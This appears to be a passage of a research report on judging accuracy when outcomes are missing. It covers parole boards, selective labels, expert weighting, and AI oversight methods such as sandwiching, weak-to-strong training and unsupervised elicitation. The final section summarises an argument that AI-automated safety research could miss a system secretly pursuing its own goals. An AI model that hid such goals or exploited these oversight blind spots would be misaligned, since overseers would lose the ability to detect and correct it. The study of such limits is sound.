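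(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that guesses at random avoids the rejected option 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 25%. For an AI that avoids it 90% of the time, the formula gives 70%. Ruling out one option provides less information than naming the right one, so the supervisor needs more cases, nearly four times as many in the 70% example.

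Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard language model benchmarks and on finance and medicine questions, and report that it could measure models' accuracy without the correct answers. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and this improved the agents' performance.

A supervisor can ensure that specialists are chosen at random, which is essential, but can't ensure that they are right when they say no. Suppose there are four options, and specialists never accept a wrong answer but wrongly reject the right one in 20% of cases. An AI that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would get an estimate of about 74%. An AI that is right 80% of the time, because it misses exactly the cases the specialists would miss, would get 81%. The worse AI would rank higher, and an AI trained on the specialists' own diagnoses is likely to share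 their errors in this way.

The method also doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because ruling out one answer is the same as giving the other. It may help in diagnosis, where each specialist knows a different part of the field, but it won't help a parole board decide whether to release someone.

### Asking people what others will say

Another approach uses what judges believe about each other. *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes asking people to give their own answer and to predict the share of others who will give each answer. One part of a person's score rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards giving an answer that is more common than people predicted, and equals the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to its average predicted share.

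Prelec proved that, under certain conditions, people maximize their expected score by telling the truth, provided everyone else does too. The main conditions are that there are many respondents, they start from the same background beliefs, and each treats their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who holds an unusual opinion will then tend to think it more common than other people do, and so has no reason to hide it. This could help a supervisor who suspects that clinicians are reporting what their hospital wants to hear. However, the scoring only rewards clinicians for reporting what they believe, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

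In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to look for the right answer. Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many expect to be in the minority. As a result, "no" gets more votes than people predicted, though still fewer than "yes". The method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer. In tests that included state capitals, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

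A parole board could use the method in the same way. Suppose 60% of commissioners think a 75-year-old prisoner is dangerous and 40% disagree, but on average the commissioners predicted a split of 75% to 25%. "Not dangerous" is surprisingly popular because it got more votes than predicted, perhaps because the minority has read the research on age and crime and knows that its colleagues haven't. If nobody on the board has read the research, the vote will be unanimous and the method can't correct it. The method needs some judges to have evidence that the others lack, and that evidence has to affect their predictions as well as their votes. A confident minority with a mistaken theory could produce the same pattern.

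An AI trained only on the board's decisions would add nothing to such a poll, because its own answer and its prediction of the commissioners' answers would come from the same records. Ten copies would add ten votes for the usual practice and ten predictions that the usual practice would win. A model that had also learned from criminology might give an answer that differed from its prediction, unless training had taught it to give the board's verdict as its own. A supervisor could use any such difference to decide which cases to look at more closely.

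## Recovering the missing outcomes

Comparing judges can't reveal how accurate they are if they share the same mistakes, but checking their judgments against outcomes can. Many fields that lack outcome feedback still have some outcomes on record. A parole board, for example, can look up arrests for everyone it released. Researchers have tried to infer the missing outcomes from such partial records, and a few have run trials to collect outcomes that nobody would otherwise have seen.

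### What the records leave open

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for the cases a decision-maker approved. Let X be the contents of a prisoner's file, D = 1 if the board releases him, and Y = 1 if police would arrest him within three years of release. A supervisor wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of arrest for anyone with that file. The records give only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for those the board released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on the records estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), although its users usually want P(Y = 1 | X).

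The two can differ because commissioners see things the file omits. If one of two men with identical files makes a threat during his hearing, the board may release only the other, and the model learns only from the released man's outcome.

Suppose a board releases 30% of applicants and police arrest 20% of those. If none of the refused applicants would have been arrested, the arrest rate for all applicants would be 6%. If all of them would have been, it would be 76%. The records are compatible with any rate in between, and more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

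Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, express the missing information as a single quantity, δ. It is the arrest rate that refused applicants would have had, minus the rate among released applicants with the same file. For any given file,

rate for everyone = rate among the released + share refused × δ

If every applicant in the example had the same file, the rate for everyone would be 20% + 0.7δ. It is 20% if δ is zero and 27% if δ is 10 percentage points. To recover the missing outcomes, a researcher has to estimate δ or argue that it can't be very large.

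The problem remains when an AI takes over the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model scores each new case and its users see outcomes only for cases that score above a threshold. If the model wrongly refuses elderly murderers, the next year's records will contain none, so retraining on those records can't correct the mistake.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

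Suppose chance decides which of two commissioners hears each case. For every 100 applicants, the strict commissioner releases 30, and police arrest 6 of them. The lenient one releases 60, and police arrest 15. Apart from luck, the two groups of applicants are alike, so the lenient commissioner's records include outcomes for the kind of people the strict one refuses. Those records also narrow the range for the arrest rate if everyone were released to between 15% and 55%, because only 40 outcomes in 100 are missing.

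*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used such differences between bail judges to test algorithms. Their method, called contraction, starts with the 60 people the lenient commissioner released, because all their outcomes are on record. The algorithm ranks them by risk and "refuses" the riskiest 30 to match the strict commissioner's release rate. If police had arrested 4 of the remaining 30, the algorithm would have had 4 arrests per 100 applicants, compared with the strict commissioner's 6.

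This test is easier for the algorithm because the lenient commissioner has already removed 40 applicants, perhaps including the most dangerous. The test doesn't show how the algorithm would have handled them. Laqueur and Copus note that this limitation matters a great deal for parole. If the most lenient member of a board releases 40% of applicants, contraction can't test an algorithm on the other 60%. They couldn't use the method in New York because their data didn't identify the commissioners.

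Chen, Li and Mao (2025) set out what such comparisons assume in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. The decision-makers must differ in how readily they release similar people. Which decision-maker hears a case must be unrelated to the applicant's hidden risk, as random assignment ensures. Decision-makers must affect the records only by choosing whom to release, so a commissioner who set unusually strict conditions of release would break the assumption.

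Even then, the data usually give only a range. To get an exact figure, a researcher can divide the difference in arrests by the difference in releases, which in the example is (15 − 6) / (60 − 30), or 30%. This rate is right for all applicants with the same file only if those the commissioners would treat differently are, on average, as risky as the rest. That is unlikely if commissioners try to release the safest people first. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, and derive ranges for cases where those assumptions fail.

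A change in policy can serve the same purpose as a lenient commissioner. If a board suddenly releases many more people, and the mix of applicants hasn't changed, the later records contain outcomes for people the board would once have refused.

### Assuming a limit on hidden differences

Without random assignment or a policy change, a supervisor can still assume a limit on δ and calculate the range of possible arrest rates. In the example with a 30% release rate, suppose refused applicants are at least as risky as released ones with the same file, but no more than twice as risky. The arrest rate would then be between 20% and 40% for refused applicants, and between 20% and 34% for all applicants.

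No data can confirm that "twice as risky" is the right limit. But a supervisor can calculate how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion, then judge whether a difference that large is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be to make that gap disappear.

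A substitute outcome can also narrow the range. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted on its loan, but it may learn whether the person defaulted on a credit card. Suppose the two outcomes match for 90% of accepted applicants, and the bank assumes the same is true of rejected ones. If 30% of rejected applicants defaulted on a card, then between 20% and 40% of rejected applicants would have defaulted on the loan.

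Comparing the accuracy of two AIs can be easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. If both give the same answers about everyone the board refused, they differ only on people whose outcomes are on record. A supervisor can then calculate exactly how much more accurate one is than the other, even though the accuracy of each remains unknown.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop a more general test for algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the share of correct decisions in each group, and unfairness by the gap in how often the groups get a favourable decision. If an algorithm fails the test, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An algorithm that passes could still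 be poor, because passing means only that some possible set of missing outcomes would make it hard to improve on. The work is theoretical, and they have not yet applied it to real data.

### Filling the gaps with expert consensus

If every commissioner refuses every applicant of a certain kind, there are no outcomes for that kind of applicant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose trusting the experts in such cases. The developer first fits a model to the experts' decisions. If the model's estimate of the chance that an expert would approve a case is very low, say under 5%, the developer records the experts' implied prediction as if it were the outcome. The developer then trains the AI on these labels and the real outcomes.

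The researchers tested the idea on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only for those reports is it known whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. On the real data the method made hardly any difference, because few reports were of a kind that workers almost always dismissed. It helped much more on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed those data so that the workers were right about every report they consistently dismissed. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the workers' consensus is correct, but a supervisor would still have to establish that it is.

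All three commissioners on the invented parole board wrongly expected police to arrest prisoners 5 and 6, so the method would record both men as arrested and train the AI to repeat the error.

A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), notes that experts may be consistent because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. It suggests checking whether the labels would treat demographic groups differently, but says this check is inconclusive. Consensus labels are safest when the experts' agreement is based on outside evidence, as when doctors recognize a well-studied set of symptoms. The clinicians in the Chapmans' studies agreed about the meaning of patients' drawings without any such evidence.

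### The New York parole study

Laqueur and Copus used several of these ideas to evaluate New York's parole board. They trained their model on the 4,168 men released, out of 19,713 people who had hearings. The model uses 91 facts about each man, such as his age, sentence and past arrests. When it compares a man who was later arrested with one who wasn't, it gives the arrested man the higher risk score 79% of the time. For violent felony arrests, the figure is about 72%.

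The men the board refused had much the same range of scores as the men it released. Either the board hardly sorted people by risk, or commissioners were acting on hidden information that the refused men were more dangerous than their scores suggested. Laqueur and Copus tested the second explanation in three ways.

The analysis began with 3,642 men whom the board refused and then heard again before the end of 2015. A model of the board's decisions gave these men an average 20% chance of release at the first hearing. If facts hidden from the model had counted heavily against them, the board should have released far fewer than 20% at the second hearing, but it released 24%. The men may have changed in the two years that usually passed between hearings, but those with better predicted chances the first time also did better the second time, which would be unlikely if the predictions had missed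 something important.

The second test used the 6,784 refused men who went free when their sentences ended. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well but underestimated arrests for violence. It predicted that police would arrest 9% of them for a violent felony within three years, but the true figure was 11.7%. The men had typically spent about nine more months in prison after their last hearing, which Laqueur and Copus argue was too short to change their risk much. The test can't include men serving sentences with no end date, such as fifteen years to life. Men with such sentences made up more than a quarter of the released men in the training data.

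The third test used a policy change. The release rate rose from 20% to 31% in 2017, after bad publicity and the appointment of six new commissioners, while the applicants' recorded characteristics hardly changed. Among 1,998 men released that year, the model predicted that 15% would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. It correctly predicted that 3% would be arrested for a violent felony. If the whole error came from the additional men, whom the board would have refused in earlier years, their risk of arrest was about 50% higher than predicted.

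These tests suggest that refused men were up to 50% riskier than their files implied. To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus also calculated results assuming the men were twice as risky as their files implied. The table gives the estimates for 2015.

| | The board | Release by predicted risk | The same, if refused men are twice as risky as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate, with arrest rates no higher than the board's | 20% | 80% | 49% |
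| Arrests within three years, at the board's release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrests, at the board's release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |

So the board could have more than doubled releases without raising the arrest rate, even on the cautious assumption. Laqueur and Copus estimate that it could also have eliminated racial disparities in release while keeping almost all of these gains. But the arrest rate here is the share of released men whom police arrest, so releasing more men at the same rate means more arrests. If the board released 49 men instead of 20 and the rate stayed at 33%, there would be about 16 arrests within three years instead of 7. Some of the additional arrests would otherwise have happened later, since many of the men the board refuses to release eventually go free anyway. Still, a supervisor who cares about total crime in the next few years should look at both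 the rate and the number of arrests.

The board also has aims other than low risk. New York law requires it to consider whether a release would make light of the crime and so undermine respect for the law. Arrest records suggest that such concerns mattered, because the board seems to have held murderers to a stricter standard. Among released men, about 1% of those convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Laqueur and Copus can't tell how far the board was pursuing retribution, avoiding political trouble or misjudging risk. Their study is good evidence that an algorithm could sort applicants by risk better than the board's decisions did, but they don't recommend using their algorithm to make decisions.

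### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

These estimates all concern decisions that nobody made, and a supervisor can learn more by changing how a board decides and following what happens. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluated such a change in Pennsylvania, where the state had begun giving its parole board a computer forecast of whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent crime or not arrested. Each forecast came with a rating of its reliability.

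Of the people released at their first hearing, 58% were arrested within two years. Berk projected that this figure would fall to about 27% if the board released only those the model predicted would stay out of trouble.

In the second half of 2012, only some forecasts were ready in time for the hearing. Nobody assigned the forecasts at random, although Laqueur and Copus call this a randomized experiment. The two groups of prisoners were similar in most respects, but 54% of those with forecasts were in prison for a violent crime, compared with 34% of those without. Berk therefore analysed violent and nonviolent offenders separately.

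The board released 62% of first-time applicants when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. It may have paid attention to some of the warnings. It released 54% of nonviolent offenders with a highly reliable forecast of violence when the forecast arrived too late, and 39% when it arrived in time. Release rates for violent offenders showed no such difference.

To see whether forecasts changed who went free, Berk fitted a model to the decisions the board made with forecasts and applied it to the cases decided without them. The model's predictions differed from 17% of the board's releases and 48% of its refusals, or about 29% of these decisions overall. That is hardly more than the model's own error would produce, because such models matched the board's actual decisions only about 70% of the time. Berk warns against taking the figures literally, and they are weak evidence that the forecasts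 changed the board's decisions.

The evidence on later arrests is stronger. Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became available, allowing for a gradual trend over time. The odds of a violent arrest, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and those of a nonviolent arrest by 19%. At Berk's base rates, that means roughly 25 violent arrests per 1,000 releases instead of 36, and 252 nonviolent arrests instead of 290.

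Anything else that changed in Pennsylvania around the same time could also explain the fall. Berk knew of no such change when he wrote the working paper, but in the notes to the published version, *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (2017), he credits a reviewer with suggesting the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a criminal justice reform, as a possible influence. Board members also received training about risk while the forecasts were being introduced, and the training alone may have helped.

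Even a perfectly randomized version would have measured arrests only among released prisoners, so it could not have identified harmless people whom the forecasts led the board to refuse to release. A board can reduce arrests by releasing fewer people, so a fair trial should also count how many people the board keeps in prison.

### Trials of AI in hiring and therapy

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) observes that the data for evaluating a new AI usually come from the decision process the AI is meant to improve. Random assignment can produce data without this problem.

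In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after thirty days. The last two increases are almost equal, so the additional employees seem to have been about as likely to stay as the others.

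That is good evidence that the AI conducted useful interviews. But it didn't choose whom to hire, so we can learn little from the trial about its judgment of applicants, and thirty days in a job is a weak measure of performance. The company also didn't know how the rejected applicants would have done. The experiment in *A Brave New World of Hiring* went further by following applicants into the labour market, where people whom one employer rejects may succeed with another.

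Randomized trials suit therapy because no one can see how the same patient would have fared without treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with the Therabot chatbot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell more among the chatbot's users than among those on the waiting list, with average reductions among users of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety. Because assignment was random, the waiting-list group's results can be used to estimate how the users would have fared without the chatbot.

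Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so part of the difference may reflect their expectations. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, and a trial against human therapists would be more useful to a supervisor choosing between them and the chatbot. An average improvement also can't show whether the chatbot's individual judgments were right, because a chatbot could help most of its users and still miss the few who were suicidal.

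### Measuring every patient

Clinics can also collect outcomes without an experiment. In routine outcome monitoring, patients fill in a short questionnaire at each session about their distress, so the therapist learns whether each patient is improving.

*Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* followed 170 therapists and more than 6,500 patients, and found that therapists' results got slightly worse over the years. In a companion study, *Creating a climate for therapist improvement* (2016), Simon Goldberg and colleagues found that therapists improved slightly at an agency that had made outcome monitoring part of supervision and had them practise specific skills. The agencies were different, and the second changed several things at once, so outcome monitoring may not have caused the improvement. In a later randomized trial (Brattland et al., 2018), the benefit to patients grew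 as the clinic gave its staff more training and support in using the results, which suggests that measurement alone isn't enough.

A developer could use such questionnaires to train or test an AI on how patients felt rather than on their therapists' judgments. But patients who quit therapy also stop filling out the questionnaires, and they may be the ones whose treatment failed. The questionnaires also miss relapses years later unless someone keeps contacting former patients.

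### Cost, delay and ethics

The most direct way for a parole board to fill the gap in its records would be to release a random sample of the people it wanted to refuse. If about 30% of such people would be arrested, a sample of only 320 people would measure that rate to within five percentage points. But if they were like the refused men in New York, police would arrest about 37 of them for violent felonies within three years. Some would have committed similar crimes anyway after a later release, but it would still be hard to justify the experiment to the victims.

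A board could instead draw lots only when its members were evenly split. This is easier to defend because the lottery overrules no agreed view, but it produces outcomes only for borderline applicants. The board would learn nothing about the people it unanimously refuses, where a shared bias does the most damage.

Other fields have easier options. An employer can hire a few applicants whom its recruiters ranked low and see how they perform, at the cost of some salaries and training. A psychiatric hospital could randomly offer extra care to patients who would not normally get it. That would show whether the extra care helps, but not what would have happened to high-risk patients without any care. To learn that, the hospital would have to withhold care from them and see who became violent, which it could hardly do.

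The delay is also a problem. Pennsylvania's researchers received their first data in 2010, the board began using forecasts in 2012, and Berk's working paper appeared in 2016. An AI company will have replaced its model many times in six years. Outcomes don't go out of date as quickly as models, so a supervisor can give the old files to a new model, provided it hasn't already seen the results in its training data. But the old cases become less like current ones as laws, policing and the prison population change.

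### When the outcome itself is biased

A complete set of outcomes can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose 30% of released prisoners in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, but police catch half of the offenders in one and a fifth in the other. The arrest rates will be 15% and 6%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people from the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky as people from the second, and more arrest records will not correct the error.

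More information about each person can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers should give an algorithm all the data they have. When a model is trained on arrests as a proxy for crime, a person's neighbourhood may help predict arrest mainly because it predicts where the police are. A model without that information would be worse at predicting arrests but could be better at predicting crime.

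In other cases, additional information can correct a bias. Laqueur and Copus included race in their model partly because biased policing may have given some Black men longer arrest records than their behaviour warranted. A model without race would give the same arrest record the same weight for everyone, and so would overstate these men's risk. Their main results were similar when they left race out.

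A similar bias affects tools that use patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their need for extra care. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues point out that Black patients in the US often cost less than white patients with similar needs. Such a tool can therefore put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

The child abuse hotline has a related problem. Its algorithm is trained to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home, but many children at risk need a different kind of help. If call workers followed the algorithm too closely, they might investigate only families that were likely to be separated. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found that workers consistently treated some cases as high-risk when the algorithm did not. When the researchers added the workers' consistent decisions to the training data, the new model was much better at identifying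 such cases.

In this case the experts' agreement may contain information that the official outcome leaves out, but it may also contain their shared biases. Researchers can't tell which from the removal records, because those records don't measure what the workers were trying to judge. Finding out would require examining the disputed cases directly, for example by sending social workers to visit a random sample of the families and assess whether the children were safe.

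## Testing on cases with known answers and carrying the result over

When a supervisor can't recover the missing outcomes, another option is to score a judge on cases with known answers and trust that score on cases without them. A driving examiner does the same thing by watching someone drive for less than an hour, then trusting them to drive unobserved on other roads. Researchers have applied the idea to human experts for decades, and more recently to AI. It works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of cases.

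### Seed questions

The best-developed version for human experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced in the late 1980s. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains the procedure. Experts answer questions of interest, which existing data can't settle, and closely related "seed" questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For a parole board, a question of interest might be how many of 100 refused applicants would have committed a violent crime, and a seed question might be how many of the people over sixty released in 2015 were arrested within three years.

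For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. If pᵢ are these expected shares, sᵢ are the shares the expert actually achieves, and N is the number of seed questions, the calibration score comes from

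2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. With 20 seed questions, the ideal split is 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert who gets 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert who gets 5, 5, 5 and 5 because their ranges are too narrow scores about 0.0001.

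An expert can pass this test with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which rises as the ranges narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so they affect the weights far more than informativeness does.

A few people can therefore end up with nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and estimated the chance that various elderly patients would die within 30 days. Only two, both surgical residents, had calibration scores above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. Choosing experts by seniority would not have picked these two, because residents are still in training. The group's estimates for the different patients ranged from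 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with Cooke's weights.

### The dispute over weighting

In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. That is a good reason to test experts, but it doesn't prove that weighting them by their scores improves the answers.

The early evidence for Cooke's weights was weak. They beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the researchers judged success with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. A proper test would wait for the answers to the questions of interest, but *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) says this is rarely possible. Researchers instead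 set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the others. When Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies in 2014, weighting by score still did better than equal weighting, according to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*.

Critics doubt that weighting experts by their test performance helps much. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as performance-based weights or only slightly worse. It also cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Luck matters in small tests. On ten questions, an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of capturing nine or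 ten true values, compared with 74% for a perfectly calibrated expert.

Some of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges rather than single figures. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 seed questions. Combining the experts' full ranges with Cooke's weights improved the forecasts by 65% compared with simply averaging their middle figures. Combining the ranges with equal weights, which requires no seed questions, improved them by 46%.

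On balance, weighting experts by score probably helps, especially when some are very bad. But splitting up the seed questions only tests whether skill carries over from one seed question to another. Whether it carries over to the questions of interest depends on how similar those are to the seed questions. In an early experiment, teachers at a technical training institution did much better than their students on questions from their own field but about the same on general almanac questions, so a test made of almanac questions would have missed the teachers' expertise.

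The method also works on panels of AI models, with limits. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used seed questions to weight language models separately for each subject. This gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, mainly because it reduced the influence of unreliable models. When all the models were strong, a simple majority vote was competitive. Seed questions are good at exposing a model that is worse than the others, but reweighting the panel can't fix an error that every model makes.

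### Experts as the answer key

AI researchers have a similar test called sandwiching. People supervise a model that knows more than they do about a subject, and experts who know more than the model then grade the result. For example, people without medical training might use a model to answer medical questions, and doctors would grade the answers. The test shows whether a method of supervision can make up for the supervisors' lack of knowledge.

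In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) warned that sandwiching will stop working once nobody knows enough to grade the models. Parole already has a version of this problem, because the Pennsylvania interviewers who might grade an AI's risk assessments could barely predict who would fail on parole themselves.

Leike suggested planting a flaw in an answer of unknown quality, so that the altered version is almost certainly worse than the original. OpenAI trained a model on code with planted bugs, and it became much better at finding such bugs. But when people used it to help judge ordinary programs, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In psychiatry, a researcher could delete a patient's recent threat from an assessment and see whether a reviewer notices. However, nobody can deliberately plant an error that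 the whole profession believes to be correct.

### Weak supervisors and easy cases

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the small model's accuracy with the accuracy the larger model would reach if trained on correct answers, and measured how much of that gap the larger model closed. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger model would reach 80% with correct answers but reaches 75% with the small model's labels, it has closed three-quarters of the gap.

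The larger models clearly outperformed their supervisors on a range of language tasks, but only barely when predicting which answers people would prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary training on human ratings won't keep working as models surpass people, though he cautioned that people differ from small models. The kind of mistake the supervisor makes probably matters too. Training on a supervisor's labels can average out erratic errors but not a consistent bias, so results from an erratic small model would overstate how well a model would learn from psychiatrists who share a mistaken belief.

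Another approach is to train only on easy cases, where the labels are reliable, and hope that the model also improves on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that this recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement from training on hard cases. The benefit seemed to shrink when the test questions were much harder than the training questions. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had already memorized some of the hard answers.

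Burns and colleagues had a less encouraging result with chess puzzles. Models trained on easy puzzles got better at easy puzzles, but on hard ones they did the same as or slightly worse than models without that training. This may be partly because puzzles that are easy for people aren't always easy for models. The researchers in both studies could measure success only because someone knew the answers to the hard questions.

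### Looking for answers that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. It assumes that a model trained on a vast amount of text may already encode much of what is true, and that true answers fit together better than false ones. One method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that let the model predict each label from the rest. Another, contrast-consistent search (CCS), compares the model's internal activity when "yes" follows a claim with its activity when "no" does, and looks for a pattern that gives the two cases confident, opposite scores.

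These methods can do very well on standard tests, but they find whatever concept stands out most to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better of two poems was the one preferred by an invented person who likes any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as the researchers had expected, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

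False beliefs can also be consistent with one another. Clinicians who thought that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes could have applied that rule consistently, and a model given their notes could predict each interpretation from the others.

### Three challenges

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argued that researchers had tested such methods on unrealistically convenient data. They built harder tests and tried a range of methods on two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Some methods used prompts, including one that repeatedly fed the model's own answers back to it as examples. Others used probes, which are simple formulas that compute a verdict from the model's internal activity. The team trained some probes without labels, as in CCS, and one on the easy task of comparing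 the sizes of numbers. They also tried two remedies of their own, one combining many probes and the other combining unlabelled data with easy labelled data.

The first challenge was a feature that stands out more than the truth. The models had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt included a professor's preference for a randomly chosen answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense.

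Features that occur naturally in the data caused more trouble. One test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, the answers from every method except one type of combined probe matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. On a set of online comments, all but one method tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

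The second challenge was a lack of bad examples. The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from ones that installed malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The probe trained on comparing numbers never saw those examples, so the imbalance didn't affect it. It reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one. In mathematics, two of the probes got worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, but unexpectedly did as well as before or better when every solution was wrong.

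The third challenge was questions with no right answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. To test this, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% would mean that the method was equally confident about both. Every method scored below 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. According to the researchers' March 2026 summary of the study, the prompting method that reused its own answers ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

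The two remedies sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable on all three challenges. The study didn't cover methods that retrain the whole model, and the mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial, so some probes learned to tell the two subjects apart. Newer models might do better. But the challenges are realistic for the fields this report covers. A model may represent what psychiatrists usually say more prominently than what is true of patients, suicides are rare, and some parole questions concern how much punishment is enough. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has the answers, a method's failure could go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong.

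### The argument about automated safety research

The stakes are highest where AI companies use AI to study the safety of its own successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could lead a company to release a dangerous system by mistake, even if none of the AI researchers is trying to sabotage the work. Their argument, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs as follows:

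1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate of the chance that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals.
2. That requires fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely test whether a very capable system would cause a disaster, so researchers must use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they reveal. They must also combine many findings that could all be wrong for the same reason.
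3. The assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems trained on human feedback produce it.
4. The errors will probably be harder to find in AI research. Training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes, share training data with each other, produce far more work than people can read, and may use arguments nobody can follow.
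5. Most sciences correct their errors over time. Physicists gave up the aether, a substance they had thought carried light, after experiments went against it. In AI safety, the corrective experiment could be the release of a dangerous system.
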